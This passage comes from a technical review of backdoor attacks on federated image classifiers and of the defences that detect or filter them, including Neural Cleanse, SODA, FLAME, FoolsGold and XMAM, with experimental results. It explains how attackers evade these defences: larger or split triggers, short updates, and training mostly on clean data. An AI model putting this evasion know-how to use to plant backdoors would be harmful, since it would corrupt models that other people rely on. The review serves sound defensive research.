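The theory and experiments suggest four reasons a defender might miss a backdoor. Each reason applies to different defences, and only some of the reasons are specific to rare inputs.

| Reason | Defences it weakens | Edge-case backdoor | Semantic backdoor on a common class | Pixel-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small weight change | Clipping, Krum and other distance-based rules | If the inputs have distinctive features | Less likely | If the pattern is strong and uses features that vary little |
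| No honest data to contradict it | Defences that slow the attack and rely on honest training to undo it | Yes | No | Mostly |
| No test data to reveal it | Accuracy checks on updates or the finished model | Yes | Partly | Yes, unless the defender recovers the trigger |
| Resemblance to an honest client with unusual data | Rules that reject outliers, including clustering | Yes | Sometimes | Less often |

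The lack of contradicting data is the explanation with the clearest experimental support. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, honest clients had correctly labelled examples of the target, and Wang and colleagues found that their attack weakened when honest clients had such examples. Without contradicting data, a backdoor lasts longer and small gains accumulate more easily, but the norm of any single update is not reduced. Pixel triggers share most of this advantage, because honest clients' unstamped images teach the model the correct label but do not teach it to ignore the stamp.

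A backdoor can go unnoticed even when the test set includes inputs that trigger it. If 20 of 10,000 test images show green cars and the model gets all of them wrong, accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points. A defender who tested green cars separately would notice the errors. With an edge-case backdoor, the defender may have no suitable images to test, and would first have to guess which inputs the attacker chose, such as planes from a particular airline.

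A malicious update can resemble an honest client's and still stand out. Krum rejected honest clients that had images of Southwest planes along with the attacker, because their updates were unusual too. An attacker using a pixel trigger is usually less likely to resemble an honest client with unusual data, though a hospital scanner that prints a mark on every image might also lead an honest client to send unusual updates.

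An attacker doesn't need all four advantages. A short update near the centre of the honest updates can get past a distance-based rule whatever the attacker's data look like, while a long update depends on a server that avoids rejecting unusual clients.

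## Pixel triggers: recovering them from the model and splitting them among attackers

A pixel trigger is the same pattern on every image, so a defender who suspects one knows roughly what to look for in the finished model. In BadNets, an early attack by Gu and colleagues, the pattern can be as simple as a white square stamped on some of the training images. On handwritten digits, the stamp triggered the backdoor more than 99% of the time, and the model's accuracy on unstamped images did not drop.

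In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues used this regularity to detect backdoors. Their method, *Neural Cleanse*, reconstructs a likely trigger from only the model and some correctly labelled images. A federated server could run it even under secure aggregation, because the server always has the global model.

### Searching for the smallest pattern

In a model with a BadNets backdoor, changing a few pixels is enough to move any image to the target label. Moving every image to some other label takes a much larger change. Neural Cleanse measures this change for each label in turn. It alters each pixel of an image x as follows:

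x′ = (1 − m) x + m Δ

Here Δ is a pattern of colours, and m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where m is 1, the pattern replaces the image, and where m is 0, the image stays as it was. Every image gets the same mask and the same pattern. For a candidate label y, the search looks for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images. The first term is the model's error if y counts as the right answer, so it is small when the altered images all get the label y. The second term contains |m|, the sum of the mask values, which is roughly the number of pixels the pattern covers. The search adjusts λ as it goes, to keep the mask small while the pattern still works on more than 99% of the images.

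The defender ends up with one mask per label and checks whether any of them is unusually small:

anomaly index = |mask size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

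Suppose a model has ten labels and the search finds masks of sizes 16, 70, 80, 90, 95, 105, 110, 120, 130 and 140. The median is 100 and the MAD is 20, so the smallest mask has an index of 84/29.7, or 2.8, and the defender flags its label. If the attacker had used a larger stamp that needed a mask of 50, the index would be 1.7 and the defender would miss the backdoor.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, while the clean versions stayed below 2. For the four BadNets models, the recovered pattern appeared in the same place as the real stamp and was usually a little smaller. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, the method also wrongly flagged 23 labels that the attacker had not touched.

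A defender can use the recovered pattern to repair the model. The researchers stamped it on some clean images, kept the correct labels and trained the model on them briefly. This reduced the attack success rate from over 97% to below 7% in every model. Training on clean images without the pattern left the rate above 93% in all four BadNets models, which supports the earlier point that honest clients' ordinary images do little to counter a pixel trigger. But clean images alone reduced the rate to 11% and zero in the other two models, where the attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons.

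### Large stamps and several stamps

An attacker who knows about this search can try to evade it with a larger trigger. On 32-by-32-pixel images of traffic signs, Neural Cleanse stopped flagging the backdoor once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. On a model that recognized the faces of 1,283 people, it could still detect a trigger covering 39% of the image, because making the model assign every face to an unaffected label took a much larger mask. A large trigger is easier for a person to notice, but in many systems nobody looks at the images.

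The attacker can also plant several backdoors. When more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign labels had their own stamps, small masks were no longer unusual, so the outlier test became unreliable. Wang, Yao and colleagues also tried nine stamps in different positions, all for the same label. One search found only one of them, but three rounds of searching and repairing reduced the success rate of each stamp to below 5%.

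### Why green cars don't fit the search

Wang, Yao and colleagues define a backdoor as a pattern that makes a model assign the target label to arbitrary inputs. By this definition, a model that labels green cars as birds doesn't have a backdoor, because it still labels dogs and ships correctly. The search for a "bird" trigger has to find one pattern that makes the model label dogs and ships as birds too, and the green-car backdoor doesn't make that pattern easier to find.

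A defender can partly fix this by searching separately for each pair of labels, such as cars that become birds. On a digit classifier, this search found a stamp that worked on only one digit. It takes more computing, since ten labels make 90 pairs, and it doesn't solve the problem of size. Green paint covers most of a car, and the car is in a different place in every photograph. A faint green tint over a whole CIFAR-10 image, with a mask value of 0.3 everywhere, has a size of 307, compared with 16 for a four-by-four-pixel stamp.

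A large mask is weak evidence of a backdoor, because a mask covering the whole image can replace it with a picture of a bird, which any accurate model will label a bird. A mask for a backdoor on Southwest planes would also have to be large, since the livery covers the fuselage and tail and its position changes with the angle of the photograph.

### Tests on semantic backdoors

*Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (2024), by Sun, Sun and colleagues, confirms experimentally that the search is poorly suited to these backdoors. They trained 14 image classifiers with semantic backdoors, including one that labelled green cars as frogs, and seven clean classifiers. Neural Cleanse missed 13 of the 14 backdoored models and named the wrong target label for the other. It also flagged three of the seven clean models. K-Arm, a later method that also looks for small triggers, never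 identified the right pair of labels.

With a cut-off of 50% probability, the detector Ex-Ray would have caught nine of the researchers' 14 backdoored models without a false alarm, although they describe existing detectors as ineffective against semantic backdoors. Ex-Ray compares the features inside the model that a recovered trigger activates with those that natural images activate. It gave the nine models a probability above 60% of having a backdoor, and all seven clean models a probability below 50%.

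Their own method, SODA, examines how neurons near the output influence the class scores. It raises the value of each neuron by 1 on a set of clean images and measures the average change in each score:

contribution of neuron x to class c = |E[y_c] − E[y_c with x set to x + 1]|

Each class then has a list of contributions, one per neuron. SODA computes how closely each class's list correlates with the average list of the other classes. The target class of a backdoor tends to have an unusually low correlation, presumably because some neurons raise its score for a reason unrelated to the class itself. In one model, the attacker had labelled every 8 on a blue background as a 3. The correlation was 0.45 for class 3 and between 0.60 and 0.74 for the other nine digits. SODA flagged class 3 with the same outlier test that Neural Cleanse uses. It then identified 8 as the digit under attack because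 clean images of 8s had an unusually high score for class 3.

The defender can do this without a trigger image, such as an 8 on a blue background. If a neuron feeds the class scores directly, raising its activation by 1 changes each score by the weight that connects them, whatever the image shows. SODA found the right pair of labels in all 14 backdoored models and raised no false alarms. Sun, Sun and colleagues also trained nine models with a penalty meant to hide the backdoor from SODA. The two that escaped detection had less than 22% accuracy, which made them too inaccurate to be useful classifiers.

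These results are impressive, but seven clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flags a quarter of clean models would still flag none of seven about 13% of the time. The models were also trained centrally, with every image that had the chosen feature mislabelled. In federated training, honest clients may have correctly labelled examples, so the backdoor may be weaker and harder to find.

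SODA did much worse in a test by Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026). In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, they imagine a consumer authority that orders a model from a company and checks it for backdoors. They trained 14 clean and 14 backdoored CIFAR-10 models for each test. Their own method trains reference models on the same data and checks whether the suspect model's outputs differ too much from those of the clean ones. They also repeated the test with adversarial training, in which a model learns from images altered to fool it. Their published scores correspond to these numbers of correct verdicts:

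| Detector | Ordinary training | Strong adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | 15 of 28 | 23 of 28 |
| K-Arm | 19 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Comparison with reference models, on test images | 26 of 28 | 28 of 28 |

Guessing would get about 14 right, so SODA was barely better than chance on models with ordinary training. This result may conflict with the earlier study's because the backdoors were of different kinds. Sun, Sun and colleagues relabeled certain images within a class, such as green cars. Berta and colleagues added images from a category outside the task and labeled them as an existing class. Neither study tested a backdoor like the Southwest plane, which resembles both kinds because it is unfamiliar to the model but still a plane.

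The comparison method needs the clean training data and the exact training recipe. The authority in the scenario has both, but a federated server doesn't have the clients' data. The server may get more use from another finding by Berta and colleagues, that many of the backdoored models also tended to assign the target label to unfamiliar images the attacker had not used. A server could therefore test the model on a wide range of unfamiliar images and check whether one label receives too many of them, without guessing which images the attacker used. But clean models also favoured some labels for unfamiliar images, so the server would need to know how much of this is normal.

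### Giving each attacker one piece

In federated learning, an attacker with several clients can divide the trigger pattern among them. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) introduced this idea, the distributed backdoor attack, in *DBA*. In their image experiments, the full trigger was four small bars near the top-left corner. Each of four malicious clients stamped one bar on some of its images and labelled those images with the same target class. At test time, the attacker stamped all four bars on an image, a combination that no client had trained on.

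The researchers compared this with a single client that trained on all four bars. They kept the total number of altered pixels almost equal, but not the number of malicious clients. In the repeated attack, each round averaged updates from ten clients, including all the malicious ones. Four attackers therefore supplied 40% of the updates, against 10% for the single attacker.

Xie and colleagues reported that the split trigger always had a higher success rate than the single attacker's trigger in the repeated attack. It also lasted longer when each attacker contributed only one scaled update. On handwritten digits, the split trigger still worked 89% of the time after 50 rounds, compared with 21% for the single attacker's trigger. Here too, the split attack had four scaled updates and the single attacker had one.

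The paper also presents the split attack as stealthier, because a small local pattern should help an update get past a robust aggregation rule. It reports that the attack evaded the geometric median of Pillutla and colleagues and FoolsGold, which looks for clients whose updates are too similar. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) still write in *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* that splitting makes each client's update less abnormal.

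Later attacks added more clients. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave each malicious client a different combination of one, two or three of four bars, which requires 14 clients. On traffic signs, this backdoor still worked 58% of the time after 120 rounds, while the four-client version had dropped to 1%. The researchers kept the number of altered pixels similar, but not the number of attackers.

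### The same attackers with the whole pattern

Lian, Zeng and Wang (November 2026) separated the two factors in *SoK*, a review with new experiments. They examined 19 studies of attacks that coordinate several malicious clients, and none compared a split trigger with a whole trigger used by the same number of attackers. *BackFed* had come close to this comparison, using equal numbers of attackers, and found the split trigger weaker.

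Their experiments had 100 clients, of whom ten took part in each round, and compared three attacks:

- one attacker with the whole trigger
- four attackers, each with the whole trigger
- four attackers, each with one piece

The researchers measured the effect of adding attackers by comparing one attacker with four that used the same whole trigger, and the effect of splitting by comparing those four with four that split the trigger among them. In the main setting, the server picked clients at random for 200 rounds, so one attacker submitted about 20 updates and four attackers submitted about 80 in total. Only honest clients trained for the next 100 rounds. The researchers repeated each configuration with five random seeds. They planned 875 paired runs, and 20 did not finish.

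Adding attackers increased the attack success rate for every seed in all 30 settings tested. The average gain per setting ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. The largest gains came from using 14 attackers instead of one. With four attackers, the gain was at most 64.6 points.

In settings where both versions had the same chance to adjust their training, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. On small networks that classify images of digits and clothing, the split attack at first trailed the whole-trigger attack by up to 56 points, because Lian and colleagues had chosen an amount of local training that suited the whole trigger but was too little for the pieces. When the attackers trained longer, the split attack did as well or slightly better.

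The researchers also repeated the scaled attack from *DBA* on CIFAR-10 and reproduced the original advantage. After 100 honest rounds, the split trigger kept 8.5 points more success than a single attacker that contributed once. Four attackers with the whole trigger kept 22.8 points more than that single attacker, and one attacker that contributed four times came within 6.1 points of those four. The advantage in the 2020 comparison therefore came mostly from making four contributions instead of one. The extra combinations of bars also mattered little. With 14 attackers on CIFAR-10, they added 1 point at the end of the attack and 9 points after 100 honest rounds. Using 14 attackers instead of one added 49 points at the end of the attack and 58 after 100 honest rounds.

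### What the model learns from the pieces

*DBA* describes an attack in which the pieces combine into one trigger. In Lian and colleagues' models, however, a single piece usually worked almost as well as all four together, and none of the models needed all four. The best single piece reached a median of 86% of the full trigger's success rate after split training, compared with 19% after training on the whole trigger.

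This makes the backdoor more convenient for the attacker, who can stamp one small bar instead of four. It could also mislead a defender who repairs the model and then checks only the full trigger, because a single piece might still work. Lian and colleagues looked at 15 papers that used DBA to test attacks or defences and found none that measured individual pieces.

### Filtering the updates and repairing the model

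If splitting a trigger among attackers made their updates less abnormal, a server should accept more of them. Lian and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with four attackers and a server that used one of four defences. One defence, FLAME, clusters updates, clips them and adds noise. Another, FLTrust, compares each update with one that the server computes from its own clean data.

| Server's defence | Attack success, whole trigger | Attack success, split trigger | Malicious updates accepted, whole | Malicious updates accepted, split |
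|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% | 21.8% | 16.6% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% | 63.5% | 58.2% |
| Clipping with weak noise | 71.5% | 60.7% | 100% | 100% |

All three defences that can reject updates accepted slightly fewer from the split attack than from the unsplit one, so splitting the trigger did not make the attack stealthier in these tests. Clipping with noise stopped neither version. Lian and colleagues did not test a lone attacker against these defences, nor did they test the geometric median or FoolsGold, so their results don't show directly why the 2020 attack got past those two. But the 2020 comparison was between four attackers and one, and the extra attackers are a likelier explanation than the splitting.

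In the first row of the table, Multi-Krum rejected about 95% of the malicious updates, whereas in *Defending the Edge* it failed to stop a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10. Lian and colleagues' attackers trained three times as long as honest clients on this task and did nothing to keep their updates small, which probably made them easier to reject. Longer training can't be the whole reason, because on handwritten digits the attackers trained only as long as honest clients, and Multi-Krum still accepted just 1% of their updates. How well Multi-Krum filters out a pixel trigger therefore depends on how the attacker trains and what the honest updates look like.

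The position of the pieces mattered more than splitting alone. When Lian and colleagues moved the four bars from one corner of the image to all four corners, the split trigger outlasted the whole one. On CIFAR-10 it was 16.6 points ahead after 100 honest rounds, compared with 9.6 points behind when the bars were close together. They don't know whether the split trigger lasted longer because the bars were further apart or because they were in the corners. The finding is exploratory because they ran these tests after seeing their main results, but it held for every seed on CIFAR-10, a greyscale version of CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

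The corner version was also harder to remove with Neural Cleanse. After the repair, the split trigger still worked 58.4% of the time, against 35.4% for a whole trigger in the same positions, though it had been only 7.1 points ahead before. No model still responded to a piece of the trigger after it had stopped responding to the full one. Both versions survived far better than the backdoors in the 2019 tests, where repair brought every success rate below 7%. This may be partly because this server had only 100 clean images, while the earlier defenders had up to a tenth of a large training set. A federated server is likely to have similarly little clean data.

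These results make it harder to compare pixel triggers with natural ones. Many defence papers use DBA as their pixel-trigger attack. Of the 15 that Lian and colleagues examined, four don't report how many clients carried out the attack, and eight don't report whether the server picked those clients at random. If such a paper also tests an edge-case backdoor with a single attacker, a difference in detection may reflect the number of attackers rather than the kind of trigger.

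## Clustering and similarity defences, 2018 to 2026

Clipping treats each update on its own, and Krum keeps the update closest to the others. Several other defences compare clients to decide which to trust before averaging, but they are based on opposite assumptions about what an attack looks like. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients that are too similar to each other, while FLAME rejects clients that are not similar enough to the majority.

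### FoolsGold: clients that are too similar

If an attacker can create fake clients, known as sybils, these may outnumber the honest ones. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) introduced FoolsGold, a defence for this situation. Sybils train towards the same false label, so their updates should be more similar in direction than those of honest clients with different data.

The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far and compares the totals. Two totals that point the same way have a cosine similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0. Client i then gets the weight

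vᵢ = 1 − (client i's highest similarity to any other client)

and the server divides every weight by the largest one. If two sybils have a similarity of 0.9 and no honest client exceeds 0.2, the weights start at 0.1 and 0.8 and become 0.125 and 1. A "pardoning" step reduces the penalty for an honest client that happens to resemble a sybil. As *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) notes, the division assumes that at least one client is honest, because somebody always ends up with full weight.

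The 2018 paper reports that FoolsGold works even when sybils outnumber honest clients, add noise, or mix in honest data. But it identifies attackers by the similarity between their updates, so it would have had little to detect in Wang and colleagues' edge-case attack, where a single malicious client joined one round in ten.

This may explain why FoolsGold did poorly in *Defending the Edge*, where the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was still 76% for a BadNets pixel trigger and 74% for an edge-case backdoor. Ten of the 100 clients were malicious and the server picked ten clients per round, so about three rounds in four would have had at most one attacker.

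In *FedSurrogate*, Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) tested FoolsGold under more favourable conditions, with four attackers among 20 clients in every round. On IID data, it cut the success rate of a pixel trigger from 99% to 0.3%. They also tested it on uneven data, using the standard method of splitting each class among the clients in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. Smaller values of the distribution's parameter, α, make the data more uneven. At α = 0.5, the attack success rate under FoolsGold was 70%, and the server penalised 42% of the honest clients along with 62% of the malicious ones. Honest clients with similar data, such as two whose photographs are mostly of cats, may well send similar updates.

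### FLAME: clients that differ from the majority

*FLAME* (2021) describes a defence that relies on the opposite assumption, that honest clients form a majority whose models point in similar directions. The server measures the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of returned models. The HDBSCAN clustering algorithm then searches for a dense group containing more than half of the models, and the server rejects the rest.

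FLAME also limits the influence of any attacker that gets into the group. If G is the global model, Wᵢ is client i's model and eᵢ is the length of the client's update, the server replaces Wᵢ with

G + (Wᵢ − G) · min(1, S/eᵢ)

where S is the median of all the eᵢ. The bound therefore shrinks along with the honest updates as training converges. Finally, the server averages the accepted models and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to S.

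The first step can go wrong if an honest client has unusual data. In a simplified example, each update has three entries. The first is for what most clients are learning, the second for an unusual kind of photograph that one honest client has, and the third for the backdoor.

| Client | Update | Cosine distance from the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honest client | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Malicious client | (4, 0, 3) | 0.2 |
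| Honest client with unusual data | (3, 4, 0) | 0.4 |

The malicious update and the unusual honest update both have length 5, but the malicious one is closer to the majority, with a cosine similarity of 4/5 rather than 3/5. A server that accepts cosine distances up to 0.3 therefore accepts the malicious update, at distance 0.2, and rejects the honest one, at 0.4. Any cut-off that admits the honest update also admits the malicious one. An attacker can get this close to the majority by training mostly on clean data.

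Cosine distance ignores the lengths of the vectors it compares, but FLAME compares whole models instead of updates, so an update's length still matters. Suppose the global model has length 10 and all updates are at right angles to it and to each other. If honest updates have length 1, two honest models are 0.0099 apart. A malicious model whose update has length 0.5 is only 0.0062 from each of them. A shorter update therefore puts the attacker nearer the centre under FLAME, as it does under Krum.

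FLAME nevertheless did well in *Defending the Edge*. On IID data, it reduced the success rate of BadNets from 94% to 12% and that of the edge-case backdoor from 90% to 14%. The study also tested FLAME on uneven data against Neurotoxin, an attack that puts the backdoor into weights that honest clients rarely change. Making the data more uneven, from α = 0.7 to α = 0.2, raised Neurotoxin's success rate only moderately, from 9% to 15%.

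### DeepSight: signs of what a client trained on

DeepSight (2022) estimates what kind of data each client trained on. It assumes that attackers train on a narrower range of labels than honest clients do, and that clients with similar training data should end up in the same cluster.

In DeepSight, the server first examines how each client changed the output layer, which has one neuron per class. A client that trained on many truck images will have changed the "truck" neuron a lot, so the relative sizes of these changes roughly indicate the mix of labels in its data. The server then feeds random inputs to the client's model and the global model and divides one set of outputs by the other. Clients with similar data should have similar ratios. *Venomancer* (2024) tested DeepSight with 20,000 random inputs for each of three random seeds.

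The server clusters the clients by these measurements and by the direction of their updates. It marks a client as suspicious if its labels seem unusually concentrated, and rejects a whole cluster if the share of suspicious members exceeds a limit, usually a third. The server can therefore keep an honest client that has data from only a few classes if enough of its cluster looks normal.

These measurements depend much more on labels than on what the images show. A client that labels 200 Southwest planes as trucks and one that labels 200 photographs stamped with a trigger as trucks would both appear to have many truck images. This fits the results in *Defending the Edge*, where the success rate under DeepSight was 45% for BadNets and 47% for the edge-case backdoor. The attacker can also add clean images of other classes to make its labels look more varied, though Wang and colleagues found that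 adding too many weakens the backdoor.

### One test of all three kinds

Zhang, Hei and colleagues (2022), in *XMAM*, tested three backdoors against the same seven aggregation rules: a pixel trigger made of a block in the corner of the image, the familiar semantic backdoor for green cars, and the familiar edge-case backdoor for Southwest planes. The server picked 30 of 200 clients per round, and six of the 30 were malicious. The data were unevenly distributed across clients (α = 0.5).

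XMAM also proposes a defence of the same name, which needs no clean data. The server treats each update as a complete set of network weights and feeds in an "image" in which every value is 1. It records the ten class probabilities the network outputs, clusters the clients by them with HDBSCAN and keeps the largest cluster. XMAM compares ten numbers per client instead of millions, so screening one round took 0.008 seconds, against 117 seconds for Multi-Krum.

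Zhang and colleagues don't fully explain why this output reveals attackers. An update consists mostly of tiny numbers, so a signal almost disappears after passing through nine layers of them. The remaining output probably comes from the change in the last layer's biases (the constants added to each class score), which depends on the labels the client trained on. If so, XMAM detects much the same thing as DeepSight's first measurement.

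When the attackers used data poisoning, clipping with a bound of 2 stopped only the pixel trigger, as did RSA, a rule that uses only the sign of each entry in an update. The geometric median stopped none of the three backdoors, while Krum, Multi-Krum and XMAM stopped them all.

The attackers then shaped their updates, either by shrinking them to a length of 0.05 or by adding a penalty on distance from the global model. Multi-Krum now failed, and only Krum and XMAM still worked. Krum doesn't always work, though. Wang and colleagues got an edge-case backdoor past it by tuning the length of their updates.

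This is the clearest evidence that semantic and edge-case backdoors get past some defences that stop a pixel trigger. But clipping and RSA only limit every client's influence, and the pixel trigger may have been too weak to succeed within those limits. Zhang and colleagues suspect this, and suggest that a model needs more training to learn a stamp that appears on many different images than to learn a few images of one kind.

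Lycklama and colleagues found that adding a pixel pattern made a green-car attack more successful under a length bound, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' result. Zhang and colleagues' explanation could also explain this difference. Lycklama and colleagues stamped only the attacker's target images, so the model had to learn the pattern on only one kind of picture, whereas Zhang and colleagues stamped images at random.

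### Green cars that a clean model calls birds

Zhang and colleagues noticed that the semantic attack had a success rate of about 30% even when no client was malicious. When they tested a clean model on the green cars, it labelled 33.6% as cars, 29% as birds and 25.2% as frogs, possibly because a small picture with a lot of green resembles many photographs of birds and frogs.

A defence that keeps this backdoor's success rate at 29% has therefore stopped it completely. Krum's rate was lower than the clean model's. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Krum's less accurate model, which made different mistakes, and conclude that Krum was no better than XMAM at excluding the attackers.

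Zhang and colleagues report that a model without a backdoor would classify the Southwest planes as cars. Their edge-case attack therefore changed one wrong answer into another, though Wang and colleagues had defined edge cases as inputs that a model would normally classify correctly.

XMAM remained effective with up to 45% malicious clients when the attackers used data poisoning, and with up to about 30% when they shrank their updates. The researchers also designed an attack specifically against XMAM, but it was meant to ruin the model's overall accuracy, so it doesn't show how well XMAM would work against a backdoor attacker who trains the update to produce a normal output on the all-ones image.

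### Comparing what the models represent

*Defending the Edge* proposes FeRA, a defence that compares clients' models by their activations just before the class scores. The server runs 64 clean images through each returned model and subtracts the global model's activations for the same images. It then measures how much these differences vary from image to image, using the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix.

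In the researchers' tests, malicious clients showed less variation than honest ones, and their five largest eigenvalues were 68% lower on average. The researchers suggest this is because a backdoor has to work reliably over many rounds, which confines what the model learns to a few directions.

FeRA flags a client if its variation is in the lower half of the round, its weights are in the half least aligned with the global model, and its similarity to some other client is in the top 40%. If the three rankings were unrelated, about one client in ten would meet all three conditions without any attack. Flagged clients keep a tenth of their normal influence, so an honest client flagged by mistake loses less than it would under FLAME.

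A short update changes the activations only slightly, so low variation may partly reflect a short update. Krum tends to select such updates, while FeRA's first filter flags them. An attacker can respond by adding variation. One attack that did so had a success rate of 96% against the first filter alone, but a second filter, which flags unusually high variation, reduced the rate to 2%.

### Pixel triggers and natural inputs side by side

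The first three rows of the table are from XMAM, and the others are from *Defending the Edge*, which did not test a semantic backdoor. Percentages are attack success rates with the defence in place.

| Defence | Signal | Client data | Pixel trigger | Semantic | Edge case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Length of update | α = 0.5 | Stopped data poisoning | Failed | Failed |
| Multi-Krum | Distance between updates | α = 0.5 | Stopped data poisoning only | Stopped data poisoning only | Stopped data poisoning only |
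| XMAM | Output on a fixed input | α = 0.5 | Stopped | Stopped (29% baseline) | Stopped |
| FoolsGold | Similarity between clients | IID | 76.4% | – | 74.1% |
| DeepSight | Signs of label distribution | IID | 45.3% | – | 46.9% |
| FLAME | Angle between models | IID | 12.5% | – | 13.8% |
| FeRA | Variation in activations | IID | 1.3% | – | 0.9% |
| FeRA | Variation in activations | α = 0.7 | 1.7% | – | 4.8% |
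| FeRA | Variation in activations | α = 0.1 | 15.7% | – | 2.1% |

In these tests, the defences that filter clients performed about the same against pixel triggers as against edge cases. The largest difference is in the last row, where the data were most uneven and the pixel trigger was harder to stop. Clipping is the only rule in the table that stopped one kind of backdoor and not the others.

The baselines in *Defending the Edge* are doubtful. The paper lists an attack success rate of exactly 0% for every defence when there is no attack, yet a model with 89% accuracy would surely give the target label to a few stamped images by mistake, so the zeros look like placeholders. This matters little for a rate of 75%, but the rates of 1% or 2% under FeRA may be just ordinary errors.

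*FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two attacks on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.4. Multi-Krum held a model replacement attack to 2.9%, but an edge-case attack that kept its updates short still reached 56.7%. This gap is better evidence about the length of the updates than about rare inputs, since model replacement depends on a long update.

Scope, a 2025 defence, stopped both attacks. It normalises each update, raises every entry to a power so that the large entries stand out, and then clusters the updates by cosine distance. Squaring 0.9 and 0.1, for example, gives 0.81 and 0.01, so the larger entry goes from nine times the smaller to 81 times. Scope cut the edge-case success rate to 5.1% on CIFAR-10 and 16.1% on handwritten digits.

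FAROS adjusts the power in each round according to how spread out the updates are. Hu and colleagues report lower rates for it than for Scope, but their paper gives two figures for the edge-case attack on CIFAR-10, 2.7% in the results table and 4.7% in the text.

### The honest clients that a filter rejects

Attack success rates don't show how many honest clients a server discards. Abacha and colleagues measured both, but only for pixel triggers. They used 20 clients, all of which took part in every round, with α = 0.5. The four attackers put a small square on 30% of their images.

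| Defence, on CIFAR-10 | Attack success | Malicious clients flagged | Honest clients flagged | Main accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.8% | – | – | 90.3% |
| FoolsGold | 70.4% | 62.0% | 42.1% | 87.3% |
| AlignIns | 87.8% | 33.5% | 40.3% | 87.8% |
| FLAME | 1.9% | 99.8% | 31.9% | 83.2% |
| FedSurrogate | 1.6% | 99.8% | 9.1% | 87.9% |

FLAME had accepted between 17% and 22% of malicious updates in Lian and colleagues' tests, but here it caught practically every attacker. It also rejected between 31% and 32% of the honest clients across all four datasets and three attacks. Rejecting five of the 16 honest clients would be 31% and would leave 11, the smallest possible majority of the 20 clients. The clustering step therefore seems to have usually kept a bare majority, however similar the other honest clients were.

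AlignIns, from 2025, examines the direction of updates in more detail. According to *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the server measures the angle between each update and the global model, and checks whether the signs of the update's largest entries match those of most clients. It rejects updates that are far from the median on either measure and clips the remaining updates. The method assumes that honest clients broadly agree on which way the most important weights should move.

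Abacha and colleagues found that this assumption held on IID data, where AlignIns kept the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 below 0.3%. When CIFAR-10 was split unevenly, AlignIns flagged a larger share of honest clients than of malicious ones. It worked well on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, even though that data was split with the same α, so α alone does not reliably predict whether a direction test will work. Abacha and colleagues suggest that honest updates are more varied when there are more classes, which makes a tight group of attackers easier to isolate.

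### Looking only at some layers

FedSurrogate, the defence in the last row, uses the observation that a backdoor often affects only a few layers of the network. Comparing whole updates hides its effect among millions of unrelated weights. The server therefore computes the average cosine distance between all pairs of clients separately for each layer. It divides each layer's average by the median across all layers and selects the five layers with the highest scores.

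The server clusters the clients using only those layers. It then checks the clusters against a score for each client, averaged over many rounds, so that it can readmit honest clients that the clustering rejected. If it still considers a client malicious, it replaces the client's five suspicious layers with those of the most similar trusted client and gives the result a weight of 0.3. The paper is unclear about the score. Honest clients are supposed to score high, but the procedure readmits clients with low scores and demotes those with unusually high ones.

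The five layers are those where clients disagree most, but honest clients can also cause disagreement. An honest client with hundreds of pictures of an unfamiliar airline might differ from the others in the same layers as an attacker who mislabels such pictures. Averaging the scores over many rounds might not help, because the client's data stay unusual. Abacha and colleagues did not test natural triggers, so their low false-alarm rate may not hold for such clients.

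FedSurrogate was also tested against attackers who knew the defence. The most disruptive attack put the backdoor only in the layers it needed. This raised the share of honest clients flagged on CIFAR-10 to 16%, but the attack success rate stayed near 1%. The defence worked with up to 35% malicious clients, but the attack success rate rose to 15% when 40% were malicious and to 75% at 45%.

### A backdoor planted by the server

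BackdoorIndicator (2024) checks each client's model separately instead of comparing clients with one another. Before sending out the global model, the server plants a harmless backdoor in it, using images unrelated to the task. *Coward* (2025) explains that a later backdoor with the same target label tends to keep the earlier one working. When clients return their models, the server tests each one on its backdoor images, class by class. If accuracy on any class is above a threshold, the server flags the client and assumes that this class is the attacker's target label.

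The method relies on honest training to weaken the planted backdoor. It doesn't require the attacker's update to look unusual or the server to know the trigger, so in principle it should work as well against semantic triggers, such as a green car, and edge-case triggers, such as a rare aeroplane, as against a stamped pixel pattern.

Neural networks often assign unfamiliar images to some class with high confidence, even without being trained to. *Coward* argues that this bias makes BackdoorIndicator unreliable and that planting random images makes the bias worse. Berta and colleagues had already seen similar biases in fully trained models without backdoors. BackdoorIndicator could therefore flag an honest client whose data happen to strengthen such a bias.

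FilterFL also moves away from comparing update directions. It tries to extract the knowledge an update adds to the model and filter out the parts that look like a backdoor.

### Large deviations and small ones

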